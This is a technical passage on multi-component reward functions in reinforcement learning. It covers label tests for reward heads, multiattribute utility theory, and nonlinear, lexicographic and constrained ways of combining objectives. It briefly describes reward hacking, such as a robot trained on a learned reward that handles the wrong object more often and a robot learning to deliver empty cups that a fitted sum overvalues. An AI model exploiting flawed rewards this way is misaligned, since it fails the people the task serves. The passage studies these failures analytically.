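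Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, and none tracked losses of progress reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, had the best score for detecting such losses, 0.37 where 1 is perfect, but it caught only 24% of them. General-purpose models responded much better to dropped objects than to misplaced ones, perhaps because a wrong placement still looks like progress. Most of these evaluators score progress or success and have no labeled components, but Liang and colleagues say that each component of a composite reward needs to be measured separately. Pairs of real runs have their own weakness, since the two runs usually differ in more than one respect. If exact edits and real pairs give the same result, neither method's weakness is likely to explain it.

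A second difficulty is that changing one factor often changes another. Atrey and colleagues call an edit "fat-hand" if it accidentally alters other relevant factors. Adding 100 grams of water to the cup makes the load heavier, so the energy head's output should change too. The engineer can include that change in the prediction, or take 100 grams out of the toolbox to keep the load constant.

For language-model rewards, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines an ideal edit as one that sets a single attribute, lets its consequences follow, and keeps everything else that produced the original answer the same. The method can only approximate this by asking a language model to rewrite the answer with minimal other changes. A simulator can come much closer because it can copy the whole state and reuse the same random numbers.

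The test can also miss an offsetting change. The R-Mask predictions of Lu and colleagues for a state between a monster and a treasure show how. If moving up, which reaches neither, is the baseline, moving right and moving left act as edits of one factor each:

| Head | Agent reaches the treasure | Agent hits the monster |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure | +1.98 (+2) | −0.03 (0) |
| Monster | +0.01 (0) | −1.89 (−2) |

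In this state, both heads have a sensitivity above 0.94 and a specificity of about 0.99, but they still contain the offsetting error of about 0.28 described earlier, which can reverse an explanation. The error doesn't appear in the table because subtracting one output from another cancels a constant. Checking the outputs themselves would reveal it, since both heads should output zero when the agent reaches nothing. An offset that varies with another factor, such as the weight of the toolbox, stays hidden until someone edits that factor.

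A network that fails the test may still produce good behavior. Michaud and colleagues put their faulty goal network into a grid with two goals, where its output was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal was still the best option, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. If the grid had an object that erased all the goals, the same network would reward the agent for going to that object.

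Reward bars can also stay the same when a component fails the test. If someone moves a potential-based term that depends on the toolbox from energy to spill, the spill reward head will respond to the toolbox, but the difference in spill value between any two actions will not change. To find out whether a failure affects explanations, the engineer can check whether editing the state changes this difference by more than new rollouts can account for.

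A label that passes the test in some states may still be inaccurate in others. This matters because training moves the agent toward states where its reward heads give high outputs, including states where those outputs are wrong. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a robot on a fixed learned reward could increase both its success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

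One precaution is to test on behavior from other policies. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) tests robot reward models on runs from two policies that did not supply the training data. It measures how well a model ranks whole runs and recognizes success, not whether labels are true. To test a label, the engineer would save states that the newest policy visits and edit them. States that no policy has reached yet would remain untested, so a pass is evidence only for situations similar to the tested ones.

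### When to repeat the test

A label can become less accurate during training even if nobody changes its definition. Early on, a clumsy cup robot may spill at any speed, so the spill head has to use the water to predict spills. Once the robot is skilled, it may spill only when it moves fast. If the head then trains only on recent runs, it can become less sensitive to water and rely on speed instead, while its error on ordinary data stays low. If heads share layers, training one can also change the others.

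It therefore makes sense to run a fixed set of edits at regular intervals while the heads are learning, and to keep those edits out of the training data. Nadaf proposes a similar check for language models, in which a set of probes runs at a fixed interval of training steps and raises an alarm when a result crosses a threshold, but has not yet tried it. The reward-head test takes little enough compute to run this way, since each edit needs only two passes through the network, but testing value heads requires many new rollouts.

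New labels from people are another reason to repeat the test, because annotators' standards can shift, as they did for the shorts-folding robot of Torne and colleagues. If the standard for "fold quality" changes but the name stays the same, the prediction in the table has to change too. Otherwise, a head that has correctly learned the new meaning could fail the test.

After training, a reward head with fixed weights always gives the same outputs for the same edits. It needs to be tested on new edits when the robot starts visiting different states, for instance after more policy training, a change in the components' weights or a move to another building. A value head needs a full retest after any substantial change to the policy, because the change alters the correct outputs even if the head stays the same.

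## When the value of one thing depends on another

Even if every component of a reward is labeled accurately, the reward may not express what people want. Someone who sends a robot for water wants a full cup delivered. An empty cup is useless to them, and so is a full one left in the kitchen.

Let a full, delivered cup be worth 10 and every other outcome 0. Write $u(d,f)$ for the value of an outcome, where $d$ is 1 if the robot delivers the cup and $f$ is 1 if the cup is full. If this value were the sum of a "delivered" term $a(d)$ and a "full" term $b(f)$, then

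$$u(1,1)+u(0,0)=a(1)+b(1)+a(0)+b(0)=u(1,0)+u(0,1).$$

But the left-hand side is 10 and the right-hand side is 0, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ fits. The earlier reward of +10 for delivery and −4 per spill has this fault. The reckless run spilled twice and earned 1.8, and it would have earned the same if those two spills had emptied the cup.

### Ranking sure outcomes

Decision theorists call features such as delivery and fullness *attributes*, and they have worked out when a sum of terms that each depend on one attribute can represent preferences. The conditions depend on whether the sum only has to rank guaranteed outcomes correctly or also has to match choices between gambles.

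For rankings, the main condition is *preferential independence*, which means that trade-offs within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes it as one of the most widely used conditions in the field. Debreu proved in 1960 that preferences meeting this condition can be represented by a sum if they are continuous and at least three attributes matter. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave an algebraic version in 1971.

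The condition can easily fail. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) describes a person who wants steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if it is steak.

With only two attributes, a stable preference on each one is not enough. In another of Fishburn's examples, $x$ can be 1, 2 or 3, $y$ can be 1, 3 or 5, and a person ranks outcomes by the score $xy+x^y$. More of either attribute is always better, whatever the level of the other. The outcomes (2, 1) and (1, 3) tie at 4, and (1, 5) and (3, 1) tie at 6. If a sum $a(x)+b(y)$ gave the same ranking, these ties would mean that

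$$a(2)+b(1)=a(1)+b(3),\qquad a(1)+b(5)=a(3)+b(1).$$

Adding the two equations and canceling gives $a(2)+b(5)=a(3)+b(3)$, so (2, 5) and (3, 3) should also tie, but their scores are 42 and 36. The two-attribute case therefore needs an extra condition, *cancellation*, which rules out such contradictions.

### Why reinforcement learning needs more than a ranking

An action value is an average over chance outcomes, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose the person is a little less strict and gives some credit for half the job:

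| | Empty cup | Full cup |
|---|---|---|
| Not delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Delivered | 1 | 10 |

A sum that gives 1 for "delivered" and 2 for "full" ranks the four outcomes correctly, at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the robot must choose between leaving a full cup in the kitchen and attempting a difficult delivery, which succeeds one time in four and otherwise ends with an empty cup that never arrives. By the person's values, the attempt is worth 2.5 on average and staying put is worth 2. The sum also gives 2 for staying put but only 0.75 for the attempt, so the robot stays put.

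Other weights don't help. If delivery adds $D$ and fullness adds $F$, the robot attempts the delivery only if $(D+F)/4>F$, which means $D$ must be more than three times $F$. But the person ranks a full cup in the kitchen above an empty one on the table, so $F$ must be larger than $D$.

The condition for gambles, *additive independence*, is stronger. It requires a person to care only about the separate probabilities of each attribute's levels, not about which levels occur together. Fishburn stated a version of it in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). In his 1970 book, he proved that an expected-utility maximizer's utility can be written as a sum over attributes exactly when the person is indifferent between any two 50–50 gambles that give every attribute the same separate probabilities.

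### A question to put to a person

A designer can check this condition by describing two robots and asking which one the person would rather have:

| Half the time | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| First half | Full cup, delivered | Full cup, left in the kitchen |
| Second half | Empty cup, left in the kitchen | Empty cup, delivered |

Both robots deliver half the time, and both have a full cup half the time, so any sum of a "delivered" term and a "full" term gives them the same average reward. A person who wants water will choose robot A, which averages 5 under the original values, over robot B, which averages 0.

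Preferences can also go the other way. *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities* (Fischer, 1972) describes a choice between two coin flips. One gives either $5,000 with a new Volvo or $10 with a rusty hubcap. The other gives either $5,000 with the hubcap or $10 with the Volvo. In a casual survey, most people preferred the second, which guarantees something valuable. A preference for either flip means that the value of the money and the object together is not the sum of their separate values.

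The designer doesn't have to try every pair of outcomes. Choose a reference outcome $(x_0,y_0)$ and set its utility to 0. Indifference between the two gambles then means that

$$u(x,y)+u(x_0,y_0)=u(x,y_0)+u(x_0,y),$$

and so $u(x,y)=u(x,y_0)+u(x_0,y)$, which is a sum of one-attribute terms. For a bridge with an uncertain cost and completion time, Fishburn's reference is $100 million and four years, and each question changes only the other outcome.

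If the person is indifferent every time, their choices between gambles also determine the terms, up to a common scale and a constant for each term. Data from a robot's ordinary runs often can't determine the terms because some combinations never occur, but we can still ask the person about those combinations.

The same condition applies across time, because a return adds up over steps as well as over components. Fishburn compares two gambles on income over two years. The first gives an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The second gives an even chance of $5,000 then $100,000, or $100,000 then $5,000. The gambles have the same average total, with or without discounting, but Fishburn suspects many people would prefer the second. A reward could reflect that preference only if the state in the second year included the first year's income.

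### What a logarithm changes

Some products turn into sums if one takes logarithms. If a robot waters a garden, the amount of water is the number of buckets times the liters per bucket, and

$$\log(\text{buckets}\times\text{liters})=\log(\text{buckets})+\log(\text{liters}).$$

The logarithm rises whenever the product does, so the ranking of sure outcomes stays the same, but choices under risk can change. Suppose one plan brings four buckets of 4 liters half the time and one bucket of 1 liter otherwise, while another always brings one bucket of 5 liters. The first plan averages 8.5 liters, so an agent rewarded for liters prefers it. If the reward is instead the base-2 logarithm of liters, the first plan averages (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and the second scores 2.32, so the agent chooses the second. Using the logarithm to separate the components therefore also makes the agent more cautious.

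The logarithm doesn't work for the original cup, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Every plan with any chance of a spilled or undelivered cup would score minus infinity, so the robot could not prefer a plan with a small chance of failure to one with a large chance.

Converting in the other direction, from an additive value to a utility, is often useful. Fischer suggests first measuring an additive value for sure outcomes, then applying a nonlinear function to the total, such as a logarithm, to fit the person's choices under risk. This gives a usable utility, but if an agent maximizes the average of the transformed total, its component values no longer add up to its action values.

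### Giving the combination its own term

An engineer can solve the cup problem with one component that gives a reward of 10 when a full cup arrives, since a reward component can be any function of the state. The sum is then exact, because the impossibility applies only to sums whose terms each depend on a single attribute.

Sometimes dependent quantities can be combined into one component with little loss of clarity. In Fischer's example of a person buying shoes, the values of left and right shoes can't be added separately, but counting pairs solves the problem. "Water delivered" is just as natural a label, and most people would find it clearer than separate terms for delivery and fullness.

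However, the label "water delivered" covers two things, so if a reward chart shows that one action is better by 10 on it, the reader can't tell whether the other action would have spilled the water or failed to bring the cup. The label also takes more work to test. Filling the cup should raise the component by 10 if the cup arrives and by nothing if it doesn't, so the engineer has to test combinations of factors instead of one factor at a time.

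Larger combinations are harder to name, and there are many of them. With 21 attributes, the same as the number of terms in OpenAI Five's reward, there are 210 possible pairs and more than two million combinations of two or more. Braziunas (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, notes that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so methods for learning someone's preferences need structure they can exploit.

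*Generalized additive independence* (GAI) provides such a structure. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes the utility as a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes, and the groups can overlap. One term might cover wine and the main course, since the wine a person prefers can depend on the dish. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) reports growing interest in these models because they are more flexible than plain sums, although plain sums were by far the most common in practice.

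Suppose the value of a delivery depends on how full the cup is ($f$), which room it goes to ($r$) and how long it takes ($t$). Fullness interacts with the room, and so does time, but fullness and time don't interact directly. With reference levels $f_0$ and $t_0$, a formula of Fishburn's gives

$$u(f,r,t)=u(f,r,t_0)+u(f_0,r,t)-u(f_0,r,t_0).$$

If each attribute has five levels, the designer needs 45 utilities instead of 125. In the gamble test, the person now has to be indifferent between gambles with the same probability for every combination of fullness and room, and for every combination of room and time.

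Both terms depend on the room, so their input groups overlap. As in the uniqueness result for restricted inputs, a function $h(z)$ of the shared input can then be moved from one term to the other without changing the sum. An interaction term can therefore make the sum exact while leaving the split between terms partly arbitrary, and no choice between gambles can determine that split.

### Multiplicative and multilinear utility

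Other forms allow interactions but restrict their shape. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, starts from *utility independence*, a weaker condition than additive independence. It requires that a person's choices between gambles on one attribute not depend on the level at which the other is fixed. For example, someone who prefers a guaranteed half-full cup to a coin flip between a full cup and an empty one should have that preference whether the cup is going to the bedroom or the study.

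If this holds in both directions, and the reference outcome has utility 0, then

$$u(x,y)=u_1(x)+u_2(y)+k\,u_1(x)\,u_2(y),$$

where $u_1(x)=u(x,y_0)$ and $u_2(y)=u(x_0,y)$. One more utility is enough to find $k$. With the less strict values for the cup, delivery alone is worth 1, fullness alone is worth 2 and both together are worth 10, so

$$k=\frac{10-1-2}{1\times 2}=3.5.$$

If $k$ is positive, the two attributes are worth more together when both contribute positively, as with robot A. If $k$ is negative, a person would rather spread good outcomes across the two halves of the gamble, as in the Volvo example. If $k$ is zero, the formula is an ordinary sum. The formula only restates the four values for a cup that is either full or empty and either arrives or doesn't. It saves work when attributes have many levels, because two curves and one number replace a whole table.

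An agent can still use this formula as a labeled sum, with components worth 1 for "delivered", 2 for "full" and 7 for "both". But the sizes of the components depend on the reference outcome. If the reference is a full, delivered cup, failing to deliver subtracts 8, an empty cup subtracts 9, and the formula adds back 7 when both go wrong. Delivery is worth 1 in the first description and 8 in the second, although every outcome has the same value in both.

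With more attributes, the same condition leads to the *multilinear* form

$$u=\sum_i k_iu_i+\sum_{i<j}k_{ij}u_iu_j+\dots+k_{12\dots n}u_1u_2\cdots u_n,$$

where each $u_i$ depends on one attribute and runs from 0 to 1. To find the constants, a designer has to know the utility of every combination of a good and a bad level, as Keeney shows. For ten attributes, that is 1,024 combinations. The *multiplicative* form is much cheaper because one constant governs all the interactions:

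$$1+ku=\prod_i(1+ku_i).$$

Here the $u_i$ keep their own scales, as in the two-attribute formula. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions under which a utility must be either multiplicative or additive. Each condition involves only two attributes at a time or gambles on a single attribute, so a person can plausibly judge whether it holds. The paper applies the method to a six-attribute problem in planning Mexico City's airport.

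With one constant for every interaction, all the attributes reinforce one another if $k$ is positive and every $u_i$ increases from zero. The form therefore can't describe a person for whom delivery and fullness reinforce each other but two safety measures partly replace each other. Unlimited penalties can also reverse preferences. In the two-attribute formula, raising $u_1$ by 1 changes the total by $1+ku_2$. With $k$ at 3.5, this change is negative once $u_2$ falls below −0.29, so improving the first attribute lowers the total. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows more generally that if utility has no upper or lower limit, the forms it studies either reverse some preferences or reduce to a sum.

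### How people combine attributes

Experiments on people's judgments seem at first to contradict each other. Fischer asked ten students to evaluate 27 job offers, covering every combination of three salaries, three cities and three types of work. Each student rated the offers as sure outcomes and also evaluated them under risk, with some students doing the risky version first. In that version, they imagined trading an offer for a gamble between the best job and the worst, and named the probability of getting the best job that would make them indifferent between the offer and the gamble.

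Separate effects of salary, city and type of work accounted for 99.2% of the variation between offers in the ratings and 98.8% in the judgments under risk. Fischer had expected clear departures from a sum under risk and found almost none. But the jobs were hypothetical, and Fischer warns that real offers might have produced a different result. The percentages also describe the group as a whole, so opposite interactions in different students could have canceled out.

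von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, tested the gamble condition directly. Eighteen people compared gambles for gasoline and ground beef, knowing that they would play some of them for real. One pair offered these outcomes:

| Coin | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 16 gallons of gasoline | 16 gallons and 10 pounds of beef |
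| Tails | 10 pounds of beef | Nothing |

A sum gives these gambles equal value. In the pairs that tested this condition, people tended to prefer the more balanced gamble, and these violations were strong and systematic. They appeared whether people stated a preference, rated its strength or gave cash values, and they did not depend on the instructions. Preferences were also fairly stable, with only 8% reversing between two sessions.

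This preference for balance seemed unrelated to whether people's values for guaranteed combinations of gasoline and beef were additive. A designer who asks only about guaranteed outcomes could therefore miss it. The experiment also had a bias: people tended to favor a gamble they had earlier adjusted to match another one. That bias affected all the independence tests, but it can't easily explain a systematic preference for balanced outcomes.

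The two results are compatible because the methods differ in how sensitive they are to interactions. In Fischer's analysis, the separate effects of the attributes make up most of the variation, so even a real interaction can be a small percentage. In the gamble test, the separate effects cancel and only the interaction remains:

$$\tfrac12\big[u(x,y)+u(x_0,y_0)\big]-\tfrac12\big[u(x,y_0)+u(x_0,y)\big]=\tfrac{k}{2}\,u_1(x)\,u_2(y).$$

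In an earlier study by von Winterfeldt, people systematically violated the gamble condition, but an additive model still predicted their preferences among apartments very well.

These experiments used jobs, apartments and groceries. They show that people don't always add up the values of separate attributes, but the experiments don't measure how strongly people's wishes for a robot interact.

### Why a wrong sum can predict well

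According to von Winterfeldt, in experiments on outcomes that were certain, additive predictions usually correlated above 0.8 with people's overall judgments, and often above 0.9. Dawes and Corrigan argued in 1974 that this doesn't show that people make these judgments by adding. A sum can closely approximate other rules when more of each attribute is always better and the judgments contain some error.

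For example, take the product of two attributes, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, independently of the other. The variance of the product is 7/144, and the best sum accounts for 6/144, or about 86% of it. The sum can capture this much because the product tends to be high when either attribute is high.

Fischer tested how far this goes by generating 1,000 random sets of attribute values and fitting sums to two rules. One rule added the attributes and all the products of two attributes. The other added the attributes and a single product of all of them:

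| Attributes | Correlation, products of two | Correlation, product of all |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.985 | 0.678 |
| 9 | 0.990 | 0.480 |

A sum approximates the first rule very well, and slightly better as attributes are added. It accounts for only about 23% of the variance in the second rule when there are nine attributes. A goal that requires nine things to go right at once is more like the second rule.

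Errors in the weights mattered less in these simulations than ignoring interactions did. With nine attributes, a sum whose largest weight was 81 times its smallest had a correlation of 0.968 with a sum whose largest weight was nine times its smallest. An engineer with limited time for questions may therefore learn more by checking for interactions than by refining the weights.

A good correlation is reassuring when the task is to predict judgments about a typical set of options. An agent that maximizes the sum has a different task, because it can look for the options that the sum overvalues. For the original cup, if all four outcomes are equally common, the best-fitting sum is

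$$-2.5+5d+5f.$$

The sum correctly ranks delivering a full cup first, at 7.5, but it also gives 2.5 for delivering an empty cup. Suppose we subtract 6 for the energy and time needed to fill the cup. Filling and delivering it is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 by the person's values, and delivering it empty is worth 0. The sum gives these options 1.5 and 2.5, so the robot learns to deliver empty cups. The correlation between the sum and the person's values is 0.82 before this subtraction.

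## Combining objectives by rules other than a weighted sum

A single component for "water delivered" solves the cup problem because whether a full cup is on the table depends on only one state. Other objectives depend on a whole run, or on the average over many runs. A hospital may want its robot to treat two wards fairly, or never to trade safety for speed. Fixed weights on per-step components generally can't express these objectives, but an engineer can keep the components and combine them by a rule other than a weighted sum.

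### A robot with two wards

Suppose a robot delivers water in two hospital wards, with one reward component per ward and a reward of 1 per delivery. Ignoring discounting, its returns are (10, 0) if it spends its whole shift in the left ward and (0, 10) if it spends it in the right. If it serves both wards, it loses time traveling and its returns are (4, 4). With a weight of $w$ on the left ward and $1-w$ on the right, these policies score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so serving both wards is never optimal under a weighted sum.

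The robot could also flip a coin before each shift to choose which ward to serve. This averages (5, 5), which is better for both wards than the (4, 4) from serving both every shift, so the coin flip is better if only averages matter. But one ward gets no water each shift. If the hospital judges each shift by its worse-served ward, serving both wards scores 4 every time and the coin flip scores 0.

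Let $G$ be the list of component returns from one run, and let $u$ be a function that turns such a list into a score. The hospital can maximize either

$$u(\mathbb{E}[G])\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}[u(G)].$$

The left-hand expression is the *utility of expected returns*, and the right-hand one is the *expected utility of returns*. They are equal when $u$ is a weighted sum, but *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on learning from recorded data, explains that with a nonlinear $u$ the order of averaging and scoring matters. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third option, which applies $u$ to the rewards at each step and then sums the results. With the minimum as $u$, the robot's policies score as follows:

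| Policy | Average returns | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns | Sum of per-step utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ward | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right ward | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wards | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Coin flip | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is all zeros because the robot can't deliver in two wards at the same step.

Mertens and colleagues match each criterion to a kind of problem. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and delay. A patient undergoing a one-time treatment cares about the utility of that one outcome. In a car crash, injury rises steeply with the force of a single impact, and many light bumps don't add up to the injury from a heavy one, so utility applies at each step.

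One problem can involve several of these timescales. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, three workers share three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and more skilled workers absorb less. On the worst task, the most skilled worker gets an average dose of 17.5 a day, while the others would get 28 and 56. Harm from one day's exposure rises steeply around a dose of 25, and harm from a month's exposure around 400. Keeping the most skilled worker on the worst task avoids high daily doses, but that worker's total reaches 525 in 30 days. Rotating the workers can lower the highest monthly total to about 408, ignoring random variation, but then someone gets at least 28 in a day. Mertens and colleagues found that each criterion led to a different schedule, and that considering all the timescales together led to yet another.

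### Why separate averages are not enough

Suppose a second robot serves both wards well on half its shifts, with returns of (10, 10), and breaks down on the other half, with returns of (0, 0). Each ward gets 10 deliveries half the time and none otherwise, as with the coin flip, but the expected return of the worse-served ward is 5 instead of 0. Value heads would make the same predictions in both cases, even if each one predicted the full distribution of its own component's return. Distinguishing the cases requires the *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of each combination of returns.

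Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict the joint distribution of returns across reward components. For each action, the network outputs a set of samples, each listing one return per component, such as (10, 0) or (0, 10). Training makes these samples resemble the rewards just received plus the discounted samples from the next state. They prove that, for a fixed policy, repeating the exact version of this update converges to the true joint distribution.

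Zhang and colleagues tested the network on mazes with a randomly moving agent. In one maze, collecting either reward made the other unreachable, and in another, the agent got both rewards or neither. The predicted samples closely matched the true ones in both. On six Atari games, the method did as well as HRA or better, but on several it didn't beat a method that predicts only the distribution of the total. Zhang and colleagues suspect that performance in these games may not depend on the joint distribution. This is plausible because their agent still picks the action with the highest expected sum, which correlations between components don't change.

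### Fairness and the worst average

A policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that every Pareto-efficient policy is optimal for some weighted sum of average returns if policies can choose actions at random. Random choice makes the set of achievable averages convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. Researchers had long believed that weighted sums could not find some Pareto-efficient policies. The (4, 4) policy is not Pareto efficient when random choice is allowed, because the coin flip beats it on both averages.

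Finding the coin flip with a weighted sum is still difficult. With equal weights, the left ward, the right ward and the coin flip all score 5, so training might end with any of them. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the left ward scores highest, at 5.1 compared with 5.0 for the coin flip. Lu, Herman and Yu fix this by adding a bonus for random choices to every component. With an entropy bonus of strength 1, the same weights would send the robot to the left ward 55% of the time. In their tests on simulated robots, the method gave more consistent results across training runs than other methods based on weighted sums.

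Another approach lets the algorithm choose the weights. To raise the worst average return, *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the weights that minimize the best achievable weighted sum. For the two wards, that sum is the larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, which is lowest at $w=0.5$. Its value there is 5, the same as the worse average under the coin flip.

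Even with the right weights, however, the sum ranks other policies wrongly. At equal weights, always serving the left ward scores 5 and serving both scores 4, although the worse-off ward averages 0 under the first policy and 4 under the second. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that rankings matter because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy. They prove that if a *Markovian* reward, which depends only on the current state and action, ranks all policies the same way as a rule for combining average returns, then some weighted sum of the components does too. Unless the same objective always has the lowest average return, no weighted sum can rank all policies by their lowest average, so no Markovian reward can either.

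Recent methods therefore optimize nonlinear rules directly. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a *weighted Chebyshev* rule, which typically scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from a target. With targets of 10 per ward and weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the robot's best averages are 5.1 and 4.9, so a small change in the weights no longer sends it to one ward permanently. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses *welfare functions*, which reward balance between objectives. The method learns a set of fair policies for users with different preferences, whereas earlier methods learned one policy for one fixed preference.

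### Strict priorities

Some objectives should never be sacrificed for others. Suppose a robot can take an empty corridor in eight minutes or cross a lobby in five, with a probability $p$ of hitting someone. If the penalty is 1 per minute and $W$ per collision, the robot takes the corridor only when $pW>3$. With $W=1{,}000$, it crosses the lobby whenever $p$ is below 0.3%. Raising $W$ lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. In a building with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty produces the right optimal policy, but the engineer must know how small the relevant risks can be. A huge penalty also magnifies errors in the collision value, as the ghost multiplier did in Ms. Pac-Man.

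A *lexicographic* rule compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward reproduces this ranking if at least two of the objectives are non-trivial and rank policies in ways that are neither the same nor opposite. A lexicographic agent can instead keep a value head for each objective. If the first objective is avoiding collisions and the second is speed, the agent discards every action whose collision value is too far below the best, then picks the remaining action with the highest speed value.

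The agent needs some tolerance because learned values almost never tie exactly, so without it, noise in the collision head would determine which action the agent chooses. But tolerances can add up. An agent that accepts an extra collision risk of 0.1% at each of 100 decisions may accept nearly 10% overall. A strict priority can also be too restrictive if applied literally, because a robot that puts safety first would never leave its charger if moving carried any risk.

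### Hard limits

A limit differs from a priority because the agent has no reason to improve on it once it is met. Suppose a fast policy averages 10 deliveries and uses 6 units of energy per shift, while a slow one averages 6 deliveries and uses 2. The hospital wants as many deliveries as possible with an average energy use of at most 4. The best choice is to use each policy for half the shifts, which averages 8 deliveries and 4 units of energy.

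With a fixed weight $\lambda$ on energy, the fast policy scores $10-6\lambda$ and the slow one scores $6-2\lambda$. Below $\lambda=1$ the robot is always fast and breaks the limit, and above 1 it is always slow and makes too few deliveries. Methods for *constrained* problems learn the weight, called a *multiplier*, during training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{average energy}-4)\big),$$

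where $\eta$ is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the robot uses too much energy and falls while it uses too little. In this example it settles around 1, where the two policies tie. The latest policy may then keep switching between fast and slow, so the engineer has to mix policies from different points in training to meet the limit on average.

Such a limit can make preferences look inconsistent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example similar to the one here. The hospital prefers the slow policy to the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. If the robot stays idle on half of its shifts, using no energy, the slow policy averages 3 deliveries and 1 unit of energy, while the fast one averages 5 deliveries and 3 units. Both are then within the limit, so the hospital prefers the fast one. This violates *independence*,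 the principle that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse a preference between them. An agent that maximizes an expected sum always obeys independence.

If every shift has to stay within the limit, the engineer can include the remaining energy in the state and rule out actions that would use more than remains.

### Limits on risk

The logarithm made the garden robot choose a safe 5 liters over a gamble with a higher average. Other *concave* utilities, which give less credit to each additional unit, also make an agent cautious. Skalse and Abate prove that such a utility of the whole return cannot, in general, be built into a per-step reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs the same way, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, neither of which affects the agent's attitude to risk.

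An agent may need to remember past rewards to do best under an objective that penalizes variance in its total reward. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between rewards of 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. The second policy is better when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

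Bowling and colleagues point out that including that reward in the state solves this example. However, a variance penalty also violates independence, and adding memory doesn't fix that. With a penalty weight of 3, a guaranteed 1 is better than a guaranteed 0, but an even mix of 1 and 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than mixing 0 with 0.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent replace the discounted sum of rewards over time with any summary it can compute one reward at a time. For a discounted maximum, the training target is $\max(r,\gamma v)$ instead of $r+\gamma v$, where $v$ is the next state's value. For an average, the agent tracks a sum and a count.

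In Lunar Lander, maximizing the worst reward led to cautious descents, and maximizing the best one led to aggressive thrusting and hard landings. An agent with a variance penalty stayed in the air until the episode ended, because both landing and crashing produce large rewards. In a test on investment portfolios, Tang and colleagues optimized the Sharpe ratio, which compares average gains with their volatility. Their method achieved a ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for the best earlier method, but the standard deviations over five runs were 0.92 and 0.79, respectively. In random environments, the expected maximum of the rewards differs from the maximum of the expected rewards, and Tang and colleagues leave a full treatment to future work.

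### Objectives with different discount rates

*A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives each objective its own discount factor and notes that most research assumes they are all equal. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can go wrong when they differ. Each day, an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

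| Plan | Play value | Work value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the agent faces the same table each day, so it keeps playing and ends up following the worst plan.

Pitis proves that if objectives can have different discount factors, no way of combining them that ignores the past can meet three conditions. The separate preferences and their combination must all satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, the agent's preferences about tomorrow must not change when tomorrow comes, and the combination must rank two options equally whenever every objective does.

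The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent works. The combined reward is now *non-Markovian*, because the reward for an action depends on the past, but the agent needs to store only one extra number per objective. A drawback is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis therefore also proposes *historical discounting*, in which old preferences gradually lose their influence.

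### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

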